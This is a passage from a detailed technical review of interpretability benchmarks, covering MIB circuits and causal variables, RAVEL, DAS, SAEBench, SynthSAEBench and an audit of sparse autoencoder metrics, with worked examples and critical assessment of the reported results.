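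A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 may also produce different text than the model does, because *m* compares only two answers, and the model's most probable next token may be neither of them. Llama 3.1 gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every IOI test sentence, but the right name is its most probable next token in only 71% of them.

A good score also doesn't show that the circuit is complete. For ordinary models, MIB has no equivalent of Wang and colleagues' completeness test. Some researchers instead measure how badly a model performs without the circuit. Mueller and colleagues doubt that this works, because removing only part of a circuit can ruin performance.

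CPR and CMD don't test explanations of what a circuit's components do. Khan and colleagues point out that MIB evaluates where a circuit is, while explaining its parts still takes mostly human analysis. Someone could submit a high-scoring circuit for "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" without knowing which component handles the carried digit.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

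One team combined existing methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores that EAP and the two EAP-IG methods gave each connection. They also used the EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for training a mask, and then averaged all four sets of scores. The table shows the results on the private test set, averaged over IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen and MCQA in Qwen:

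| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of the three attribution methods | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Mask started from EAP-IG-inputs | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The full combination improved CPR but only matched the baseline on CMD. Most of the gain came from GPT-2 small, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.43. On MCQA it rose only from 1.15 to 1.19. Averaging the attribution methods alone brought no overall gain, although Mondorf and colleagues describe its improvements as consistent.

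Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how to select connections from them. They computed the scores on ten resampled versions of the training data. Some connections had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others, including 9.1% of those in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% of those in Qwen on MCQA. These connections seem to help the model on one set of sentences and harm it on another, so the team filtered them out.

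On the validation data, this filter raised CPR in all six combinations Nikankin and colleagues tested but worsened CMD in four. A rule that reserves a minimum share of the circuit for connections with positive scores worked better for CMD. They also replaced the usual greedy selection, which adds one connection at a time, with a search for the connected set that has the highest total score. This search found sets with much higher totals but hardly better faithfulness. They take this as a sign that the scores themselves don't reflect the connections' true importance.

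The third team, Brunello and others, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small on IOI but 0.57 for Qwen on the same task.

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the score. They suggest that removing unstable components may make a circuit behave more like the full model. The validation results don't support this for the filter alone, which usually made CMD worse. Many entries covered only a few combinations, and nobody compared how much computation the methods needed. The comparison with older methods is also slightly uneven. Arad and colleagues describe all the results as private-test scores, but the figures for the older methods are the public-test scores that Mueller and colleagues had reported.

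### How much a circuit changes with the data

Given the unstable connections, a method might not find the same circuit again. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studied this for EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The tasks were IOI, choosing a later year, and choosing a verb form that agrees with a singular or plural noun.

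They first measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. With EAP, which approximates these effects, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 independent inputs reduces a standard deviation of half the mean to an uncertainty of about 5% in the average. But when many connections have similar scores, even small errors can change which ones are selected.

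To compare circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the same as ERASER's intersection over union but counts connections instead of words. They also measured how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's:

| How the data changed | Average Jaccard index | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples 100 times | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
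| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

If two circuits of 100 connections each have a Jaccard index of 0.56, they share about 72 connections. The rows aren't fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb task. Errors on that task were about 75% for one of the Llama models, so leaving the task out probably makes the last row look better.

The choice of settings could matter even more than the data. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG-inputs found a circuit with 28 connections. Changing the ablation values and taking the median over inputs instead of the sum gave a circuit with 10 connections, only three of which were also in the first circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.09).

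This is strong evidence that one run isn't enough to establish a circuit, but some of the most extreme cases involve circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour. The IOI circuits in the same comparison had only 3 to 12 connections, and their answers differed from the model's at least 69% of the time. Low overlap is less surprising between such circuits than between circuits that match the model. Circuits of very different sizes also can't have a high Jaccard index, even if one contains the other.

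Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the deeper problem that several circuits may explain a behaviour equally well. More data or better estimates could reduce the instability, but might still leave more than one circuit. Their measure also counts all connections equally, so a circuit could look unstable even if its most important connections stayed the same and only minor ones changed.

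They recommend that researchers resample their data at least 100 times and report how much the circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. MIB's scores don't include a measure of stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) is stricter and seeks a guarantee that the circuit will stay the same as long as changes to the dataset stay within a set limit.

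## Causal variables inside models in RAVEL and MIB

MIB's second track tests whether part of an internal vector holds one causal variable of a proposed algorithm, such as the carried digit. This is a more specific claim than the circuit track tests. The evaluation again intervenes on the model, but it now compares the model's output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding change to that variable.

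### The carried digit in 17 + 25

For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues propose the method that children learn at school. For 17 + 25, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. The tens are then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42. The counterfactual input is 30 + 47, where the ones digits add up to only 7 and the carried digit is 0. The test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25, but set the carried digit to 0, its value for 30 + 47. The tens are now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the algorithm outputs 32.
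2. Run the model on 30 + 47 and save the part of the vector that supposedly holds the carried digit.
3. Run the model on 17 + 25, overwriting that part with the saved value.
4. Compare the outputs. Only "32" counts as a success.

Since 32 is the wrong sum, the model is unlikely to output it unless the replaced part holds the carried digit. If the model still answers 42, replacing the part made no difference. If it answers 72, the part probably holds the tens digit of the sum, which is 7 for 30 + 47. If it answers 64, the part probably holds the second number, because 17 + 47 = 64. The score is the share of input pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree, the same interchange intervention accuracy that InterpBench uses. The test includes only inputs that the model answers correctly without intervention.

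### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

In the addition example, a single output shows whether the intervention changed too much. Checking this for facts about a city takes several prompts. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can find the part of a vector that holds one attribute of a city without the others. Its dataset has 3,552 cities with six attributes each, including country, continent and language. It also covers four other kinds of entity, such as Nobel laureates and verbs.

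Suppose a method proposes that a certain part of the vector encodes a city's continent. The experimenter saves that part while the model processes "Tokyo is a large city" and inserts it while the model processes "Paris is in the continent of". The model should then output "Asia". With the same replacement, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". If it outputs "Japanese", the part encodes more than the continent.

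Huang and colleagues score the two requirements separately and average them:

- Cause = the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other city's value
- Iso = the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same
- Disentangle = ½ × (Cause + Iso)

Neither score is enough by itself. Replacing everything the model knows about Paris with what it knows about Tokyo would give a perfect Cause score but an Iso score of 0, and replacing nothing would give the reverse. Both would have a Disentangle score of 0.5 (ignoring cities that share a value), so only higher scores show that a method has separated one attribute from the others.

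MIB includes a version of this test with country, continent and language. Half of its prompts ask about the attribute that should change.

### Five ways to choose part of a vector

Mueller and colleagues compared five methods:

- *Whole vector* replaces the entire vector at a token position.
- *Masked dimensions* replaces some of the numbers in the vector. A mask, learned in training, selects them.
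- *Masked components* first describes the vector by its principal components, the directions in which the model's activations vary most, and then learns a mask over those.
- *Masked SAE features* learns a mask over the features of an existing sparse autoencoder. It keeps the part of the original vector that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.
- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), by Geiger and others, learns the directions themselves. Training adjusts them so that replacing the values along them makes the model give the algorithm's answer as often as possible.

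The simplest form of DAS uses one direction **a** of length 1. If **b** is the vector for the base input and **c** the vector for the counterfactual, the new vector is:

**b** + ((**c** − **b**) · **a**) **a**

For example, let **b** = (3, 1), **c** = (1, 5) and **a** = (0.6, 0.8). The difference **c** − **b** is (−2, 4), and its dot product with **a** is −1.2 + 3.2 = 2. The new vector is (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6). It matches **c** along **a** and matches **b** at right angles to **a**. A mask over the two original numbers could not produce this vector, because it can only take each number from **b** or **c**.

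In MIB, DAS used 16 directions for the carried digit. For the city attributes, the number of directions was one eighth of the residual stream's dimension. The three masking methods also train on the algorithm's answers, but they can only choose among fixed units, which gives DAS a built-in advantage.

### Results on cities

The table shows accuracy in percent for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

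| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Masked dimensions | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Masked SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Masked components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

DAS did best on all three attributes. But an intervention with no effect would score about 50%, or more when the two cities share the attribute, and the results don't include this baseline. Averaged over layers, only DAS and masked dimensions scored above 50% on country.

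Country was also a difficult case in Huang and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters). None of their five supervised methods could fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. When ordinary DAS replaced the continent, it also changed the time zone 62% of the time. The difficulty may come from the model itself. If it infers a city's language from its country, changing the country should change the language too. The agreement between methods is only weak evidence for this, because all five look for linear parts of the vector and could all miss a nonlinear separation.

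Huang and colleagues also trained a version of DAS to leave the other attributes unchanged. This raised the Disentangle score from 57.3% to 65.6% on prompts with new wording, and from 56.5% to 60.1% on cities absent from training.

### Multiple choice and the repeated name

For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds the position of the correct option and then its letter. Suppose the base question has options A to D, and the counterfactual has options P to S with the second one correct. Setting the position variable to its counterfactual value should produce "B", the base question's second letter, while doing the same to the letter variable should produce "Q".

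On easy science questions in Gemma 2, DAS averaged 76% for the position variable, compared with 63% for masked dimensions and 43% for the whole vector. For the letter variable, even the whole vector reached 100% in its best layer. That score is trivial, because the vector at the end of the last layer determines the next token, so replacing it replaces the answer. Such trivial scores are a good reason to report the average over layers as well as the best layer.

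The evidence is weaker for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. There, the algorithm predicts the difference between the two names' logits from the position and identity of the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues had found in the S-Inhibition Heads:

logit difference = 0.05 + 2.01 × position signal + 0.77 × identity signal

Each signal is 1 normally and −1 when the intervention reverses it. DAS had the lowest mean squared error for both variables, 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, but masked dimensions were almost as good for position (2.22). Predictions for identity were therefore typically off by about 1.4, while reversing the identity signal should change the logit difference by only 1.5. Some of this error probably comes from differences between sentences that the algorithm ignores, but the result is still little evidence that DAS isolated the name's identity.

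### The missing carried digit

No method clearly found the carried digit. In Gemma 2, all five methods averaged between 29% and 33%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. In Llama 3.1, DAS averaged 54% and masked dimensions 47%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that scores are higher in Llama because its tokenizer keeps a number such as 17 as one token, while Gemma's splits it into digits.

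Even Llama's result probably doesn't reflect a carried digit. Half of the test pairs are random, like 17 + 25 and 30 + 47. The other half differ in the carried digit but keep the tens digits the same, like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Setting the carried digit to 0 in 17 + 75 gives 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71. A part of the vector that holds the tens digit of the sum would therefore pass the test on these pairs. It would score at least 50% overall, close to what DAS achieved, without containing a carried digit. On the random pairs alone, Mueller and colleagues report "a total failure" for Llama, and they also think DAS had found the tens digit.

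They suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that linear methods cannot find. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. A method that misses a variable in an InterpBench network has failed, but a low score on an ordinary model may mean only that the proposed algorithm is wrong.

### SAE features against plain dimensions

One of MIB's most discussed findings is that SAE features were no better than the plain dimensions of the vector. Mueller and colleagues compared the two in 16 combinations of model, task and variable, and SAE features had the lower average in every one, by 1 to 14 points. The results at the best layer were less one-sided, with SAE features one point ahead for continent and language in Gemma 2.

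Huang and colleagues had also found that SAEs did poorly. On Llama 2, their autoencoder had Disentangle scores of 47% to 49%, slightly below what an intervention with no effect should get. But their comparison put SAEs at two disadvantages that MIB removes. The replaced vector also contained the autoencoder's reconstruction errors, and a separate classifier selected the features without testing the effect of changing them. MIB's result is therefore better evidence about SAEs.

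SAEs can be defended as tools for discovery without labels. They produce features before anyone has a hypothesis, whereas DAS can only look for a variable that someone has already proposed, and it needs examples of the right answers. Mueller and colleagues partly accept this defense, since they treat DAS as an upper target for unsupervised methods.

This explains why SAEs score lower than DAS, but not why they do no better than plain dimensions. Both masking methods used the same labels to select their units, and neither used labels to create them. If SAE features matched the variables of these algorithms better than plain dimensions do, masks over them should have scored higher. However, an SAE has many more features than the vector has dimensions, which could have made a good mask harder to learn. The finding is therefore evidence against using SAE features to locate a variable that a researcher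 can already name. MIB doesn't test how useful they are for finding unexpected variables.

### Non-linear methods in the 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP competition also had a track for causal variables. One team, Hirlimann and others, entered two variants of DAS. The first adds a small neural network to the training of the directions, and the second adds only a simple non-linear function. Arad and colleagues report these averages for Llama 3.1:

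| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| DAS with a neural network | 83 | 70 | 72 | not submitted |
| DAS with a non-linear function | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 |

The gains on cities were large, at 8 to 12 points, but the team didn't submit results for Gemma 2 on this task. The gains on multiple-choice questions were at most four points, and the carried digit was no easier to find than before.

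Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. It isn't clear how far this warning applies to the first variant. They describe its neural network as active only during training. If so, the mapping that MIB finally tests could still be linear.

### Whether a flexible mapping can match any algorithm

The theoretical basis for this warning comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They consider any reversible mapping that turns a layer's vector into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. DAS allows only rotations and similar linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, provided that:

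- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- every layer's vector still identifies the input exactly
- every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough room to arrange the variables in the algorithm's order

In the addition example, such a mapping could do the addition itself, so an intervention could succeed perfectly even if the model never used a carried digit. From the vector for 17 + 25, the mapping can identify the two numbers, compute that the carried digit is 1, and store that digit separately. The experimenter then replaces the 1 with a 0. The third condition guarantees that some vector makes the model output 32, and the reverse mapping returns such a vector.

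A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't show that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained mappings for the IOI task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second name. With a flexible eight-layer mapping, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear mapping, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose during that model's training roughly as the model learned the task.

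These accuracies come from inputs held out of training, so the mappings didn't just memorise individual examples. But on a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one algorithm's accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, with every type of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their mapping, but it still shows that a match with an arbitrary algorithm can be hard to learn in practice. Testing on new content, as RAVEL does with cities absent from training, makes a spurious match even harder to achieve, because a mapping that looks up each city's country has no entry for a new city.

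Requiring the mapping to be linear doesn't completely remove the problem. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested linear methods on 29 grammatical tasks. In one, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method proposes a single direction, and the score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds shift towards the other verb when the value along that direction changes. If the odds go from 9:1 for "is" to 9:1 for "are", they have shifted by a factor of 81, and the score is 4.4.

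Arora and colleagues also gave each method a control task with meaningless answers. Singular subjects now had to lead to "dog" and plural ones to "give", for example. A method that does well here is good at forcing outputs, whether or not the model has a matching mechanism. The table shows the results for the largest Pythia model they scored, with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Method | Score | Score after subtracting the control |
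|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |

The probe learns to predict singular or plural without access to the model's output. DAS at first scored nearly three times as high as the probe, but fell behind both simpler methods after the subtraction. The probe was also ahead in every other model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS even found some effect in a Pythia model with random weights. Its lead in MIB may therefore come partly from its ability to force outputs, though MIB's requirement that other attributes stay the same should limit this.

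Sutter and colleagues describe a remaining dilemma. Linear mappings may miss variables that a model stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that models store some this way, but more flexible mappings may find variables that the model doesn't have. They see no principled way to decide how flexible a mapping should be. This makes it harder to settle whether a model computes the carried digit, because Mueller and colleagues hope that more complex feature spaces will reveal it. If a non-linear method reaches a high score on 17 + 25, researchers will need to check that it fails on a copy of the model with random weights before concluding that the model carries the one.

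## Sparse autoencoder features in SAEBench and SynthSAEBench

MIB used sparse autoencoders to locate variables that researchers had already named, but the main purpose of sparse autoencoders is to find features without deciding in advance what to look for. Here, an explanation is either a single feature, usually with a short written description, or a whole *dictionary* of thousands of features. Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so benchmarks either rely on indirect measures or replace the model with artificial data.

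### Training an SAE

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a model's vector **x** into a longer list **h**, with one number for each feature and zeros for most of them. The decoder holds a direction for each feature and adds up these directions, in proportion to the numbers in **h**, to rebuild the original vector. In the standard design:

**h** = ReLU(*W*₁**x** + **b**₁)

**x̂** = *W*₂**h** + **b**₂

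loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *h*ᵢ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. λ sets the balance between the two. *L0* is the average number of active features per token. By the usual standard, one SAE is better than another if it reconstructs more accurately at the same L0.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, consider accurate reconstruction with few active features necessary but not sufficient. A dictionary with a separate feature for every possible vector would reconstruct each vector perfectly using one active feature (an L0 of 1), but it would only list the vectors without explaining them.

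A more common failure is *feature absorption*, which can happen whenever one concept implies another. Suppose a text about a pig adds 3 units along a "mammal" direction and 4 units along a perpendicular "pig" direction. An SAE with one feature for each concept incurs a penalty of 3λ + 4λ = 7λ. If the "pig" feature instead points along the combined direction, it can reconstruct the same vector alone with a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours a "mammal" feature that doesn't activate for pigs. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases and L0 is better in the second, but anyone who reads the "mammal" feature will think the model doesn't treat pigs as mammals.

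### The eight metrics of SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues therefore score SAEs on four capabilities with eight metrics:

| Capability | Metric | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Replace the model's vector with the SAE's version and measure how well the model still predicts the next token |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a concept, such as a language or a profession, on only 1, 2 or 5 features |
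| | Absorption | Find the features for a first letter, such as S, and measure how much other features stand in for them |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature and predict from the description where it is active |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Suppress features typical of biology texts and check that the model fails questions on dangerous biology but not on other subjects |
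| | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Remove features for an unwanted concept from a biased classifier |
| | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove features for one class and check that only that class's classifier gets worse |
| | RAVEL | Copy features from one city to another and check that only the chosen attribute changes |

SCR starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so that it can use gender instead of profession. The experimenter sets the features most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the share of the possible improvement:

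SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If the biased classifier gets 60% right, removing the features raises this to 74%, and an unbiased classifier gets 95%, the score is (0.74 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.40. TPP is the intended classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss in the other classifiers. If removing the "dentist" features lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the others' by 3 on average, the score is 0.17.

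Both metrics measure how intervening on features affects a separate classifier. Only loss recovered, unlearning and RAVEL measure the effect on the language model's own output.

### Scoring a written description

SAEBench uses GPT-4o mini as both explainer and judge to score feature descriptions. The explainer reads passages in which a feature is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description. The judge receives that description and 14 other passages in random order. Two contain the feature's strongest activations, two more are passages in which it is active, and ten are random. The judge predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy over 1,000 features.

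Most features are inactive on most random text, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 10 times out of 14 (71%). A score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline. The test also covers only when a feature is active, not how it affects the model's output.

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs from the trained model had only slightly better descriptions, although they did much better on sparse probing and SCR. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so a description can predict a feature's activity well just by naming a pattern in the input text.

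*FIND* (2023), an earlier benchmark, tests descriptions against functions whose structure the experimenters know. The system being tested, typically a language model, has access only to a function's inputs and outputs. It chooses inputs to try, then writes a description of the function. The benchmark compares this description with others or uses it to predict the function's outputs. For example, if a function responds to countries on the Pacific, a system that tries only "Japan", "Mexico" and "Peru" might answer "countries". Trying "France" as well would show that this description is too broad.

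*FIND* concluded that language models alone were unlikely to automate such work reliably. That conclusion was about the models of 2023, but *FIND*'s design still has an advantage over SAEBench's score. When a description of an SAE feature fails, either the describer or the feature could be at fault, whereas a failed description of a known function can only be the describer's fault.

### How rankings change between metrics

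Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million). The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. There were seven architectures. Apart from the standard ReLU design, the most important here are:

- *TopK*, which keeps the *k* most active features for each token
- *BatchTopK*, which keeps *k* per token on average over a batch
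- *JumpReLU*, which learns a threshold for each feature
- *Matryoshka*, which trains nested dictionaries, so that a small first group of features must reconstruct the vector without the rest

Nesting should discourage absorption, because the small group has to cover general concepts such as "mammal" before specific ones are available.

Among the largest dictionaries on Gemma with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK scored highest on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. But Matryoshka was best on five of the eight metrics at typical L0 values: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. ReLU was worst on most of the same metrics, although ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at detecting a concept with a single feature.

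Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and descriptions but made absorption and SCR worse for most architectures. Matryoshka SAEs, however, generally improved on SCR as dictionaries grew and got only slightly worse on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that large dictionaries split general concepts into narrower ones, and that the nesting in Matryoshka SAEs prevents this. On the small Pythia model, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR, possibly because that model represents professions and demographics less clearly.

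Karvonen and colleagues don't combine the metrics into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary. Separate scores are reasonable for a practitioner who needs, say, good unlearning, but they don't show which SAE found the model's real features. Different metrics rank SAEs differently, and there is no known set of real features to check the rankings against.

### Artificial vectors with true features

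Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide such a reference by generating the vectors themselves. Their standard dataset has 16,384 true features, each a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. It produces a vector in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for each feature, in such a way that some features tend to have high numbers together. A feature becomes active if its number passes a threshold. Common features have low thresholds and rare ones high thresholds.
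2. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, and a feature can be active only if its parent is. If "dog" and "bird" both come up under "animal", one of them is switched off at random. If "animal" isn't active, both are.
3. Give every active feature a strength, typically around 4 or 5. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant vector.

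About 34 features are active in an average vector. There are more feature directions than the 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap (superposition). The SAE receives only the finished vectors.

Two scores compare an SAE's features with the true features. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) finds the best one-to-one matching between the SAE's directions and the true directions, then averages the cosine similarity of the matched pairs. *F1* measures whether an SAE feature is active at the same times as the true feature it matches best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 features, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the models do.

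SynthSAEBench reproduces several findings from language models. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally. Raising L0 made SAE features detect more of the cases where the true feature was active, but also produced more false positives. The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with the true labels averaged 0.974. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the regression used the best threshold for each feature, while an SAE feature counted as active whenever it was above zero.

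### The failure of Matching Pursuit

*Matching Pursuit* SAEs choose their features one at a time. They find the feature that best fits the vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on what remains until they have chosen *k* features. This is more flexible than a standard encoder, which scores all features at once. Matching Pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstruction in SynthSAEBench, but their MCC and F1 scores were poor.

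To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other architectures reconstructed less well. Matching Pursuit reconstructed better, but its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between true features to rebuild the vector without learning the features. Matching Pursuit SAEs for language models had already shown a similar pattern, with good reconstruction but poor SAEBench scores. Looking for the cause required artificial data, because researchers don't know a language model's true features and can't control how much they overlap.

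Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails on data made of linear features is unlikely to work on a real model. That argument is stronger here than for compiled networks such as Tracr's, since SAEs assume linear features by design. But the best SAE on artificial data may not be the best on a real model. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much they overlap, and the benchmark's settings can affect the ranking. For example, the standard ReLU design had the highest MCC when feature strengths varied greatly.

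### An audit of the metrics

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses this artificial data to test SAEBench's metrics. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench. The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, and *sae-probes*, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5.

For the main test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, one for each combination of five architectures (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) and seven L0 values. He added a *perfect oracle*, which has the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and outputs their exact activity, and three degraded controls based on a JumpReLU SAE. Two of the controls have random weights, and one of these is adjusted to match the original's L0. The third has a shuffled decoder, so each feature is active at the right times but writes another feature's direction.

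Only sparse probing, SCR and TPP could be compared with the ground truth, because automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a language model. The table shows how closely each metric's ranking of the 35 trained SAEs matched their ranking by MCC (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). The columns differ in how many features the classifier used or the experimenter removed.

| Metric | Few features | More | Most |
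|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The sparse probing row reports results for concepts that combine several true features. TPP also followed MCC more closely on true features outside the SAE's range than on those inside it, though a good metric should do the opposite.

The oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at its standard setting of ten features, even though this setting looks acceptable in the table. One possible reason is that the oracle needs only one or two features for the unwanted concept, so removing ten also removes others that the classifier may need. This would also explain why better SAEs score worse when hundreds of features are removed.

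### Which metrics notice a broken SAE

Chanin also damaged an SAE for Gemma 2 in two of these ways and ran all six metrics on it:

| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
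| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't affect the first three metrics, because they use only the encoder. The random SAE's automated interpretability score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that a judge could get by always answering "no". Chanin says the other three metrics all clearly detect both kinds of damage, but this is doubtful for TPP, because the intact SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

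Together, the two experiments show how far each metric can separate the oracle from the controls:

- *Sparse probing* should put the oracle above the random controls but barely above the shuffled one. Nearly every trained SAE already scored over 0.99 at detecting a single true feature with 16 SAE features, and shuffling the decoder doesn't change that score.
- *SCR* probably puts the oracle above all three controls, since the damaged Gemma SAEs scored about zero, but it fails to put the oracle first.
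- *TPP* may do the same, but its scores at the standard setting are so small and noisy that the order means little.
- *RAVEL* and *automated interpretability* have no oracle result. RAVEL at least detects both kinds of damage.

MCC, the reference, has a similar limitation. It compares the decoder's directions with the true ones in whatever order fits best, so shuffling the decoder doesn't change the score. A high correlation with MCC therefore doesn't show that a metric detects mismatches between a feature's activity and its direction.

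### Noise and small differences

Researchers usually compare similar SAEs, so small differences matter. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same Gemma SAE with different random seeds. He used the spread to estimate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable. This threshold was 0.008 for sae-probes with five features and 0.016 for automated interpretability. For TPP with 50 features it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

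He also tracked SAEs' scores during training. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, so SAEs that had barely learned anything scored higher than finished ones. SCR scores fell even at the standard setting for two of four SAEs.

In the hardest test, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished differences between the designs from random variation. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error, which reveal little about what the features mean. The other three were RAVEL's main score and two versions of sae-probes.

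Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and calls sae-probes the most reliable metric. The case against TPP is strong, but the case against SCR is more mixed because its standard setting correlated with MCC on the main dataset. Chanin also reports that this correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on variants of the data, but each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few for a stable estimate. Sae-probes doesn't use the decoder, so it can't replace a test of what features do.

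SAEBench's result for Matryoshka SAEs is still fairly well supported after the audit. SCR and TPP no longer count as evidence for it, but Matryoshka SAEs also led on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption (which Chanin didn't audit), and on the true features in SynthSAEBench.

### AxBench: SAEs against simpler methods

Comparing SAEs with each other doesn't show whether they are worth using. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler ways of detecting a concept in a text and of *steering* a model, which means making it include the concept in its answers.

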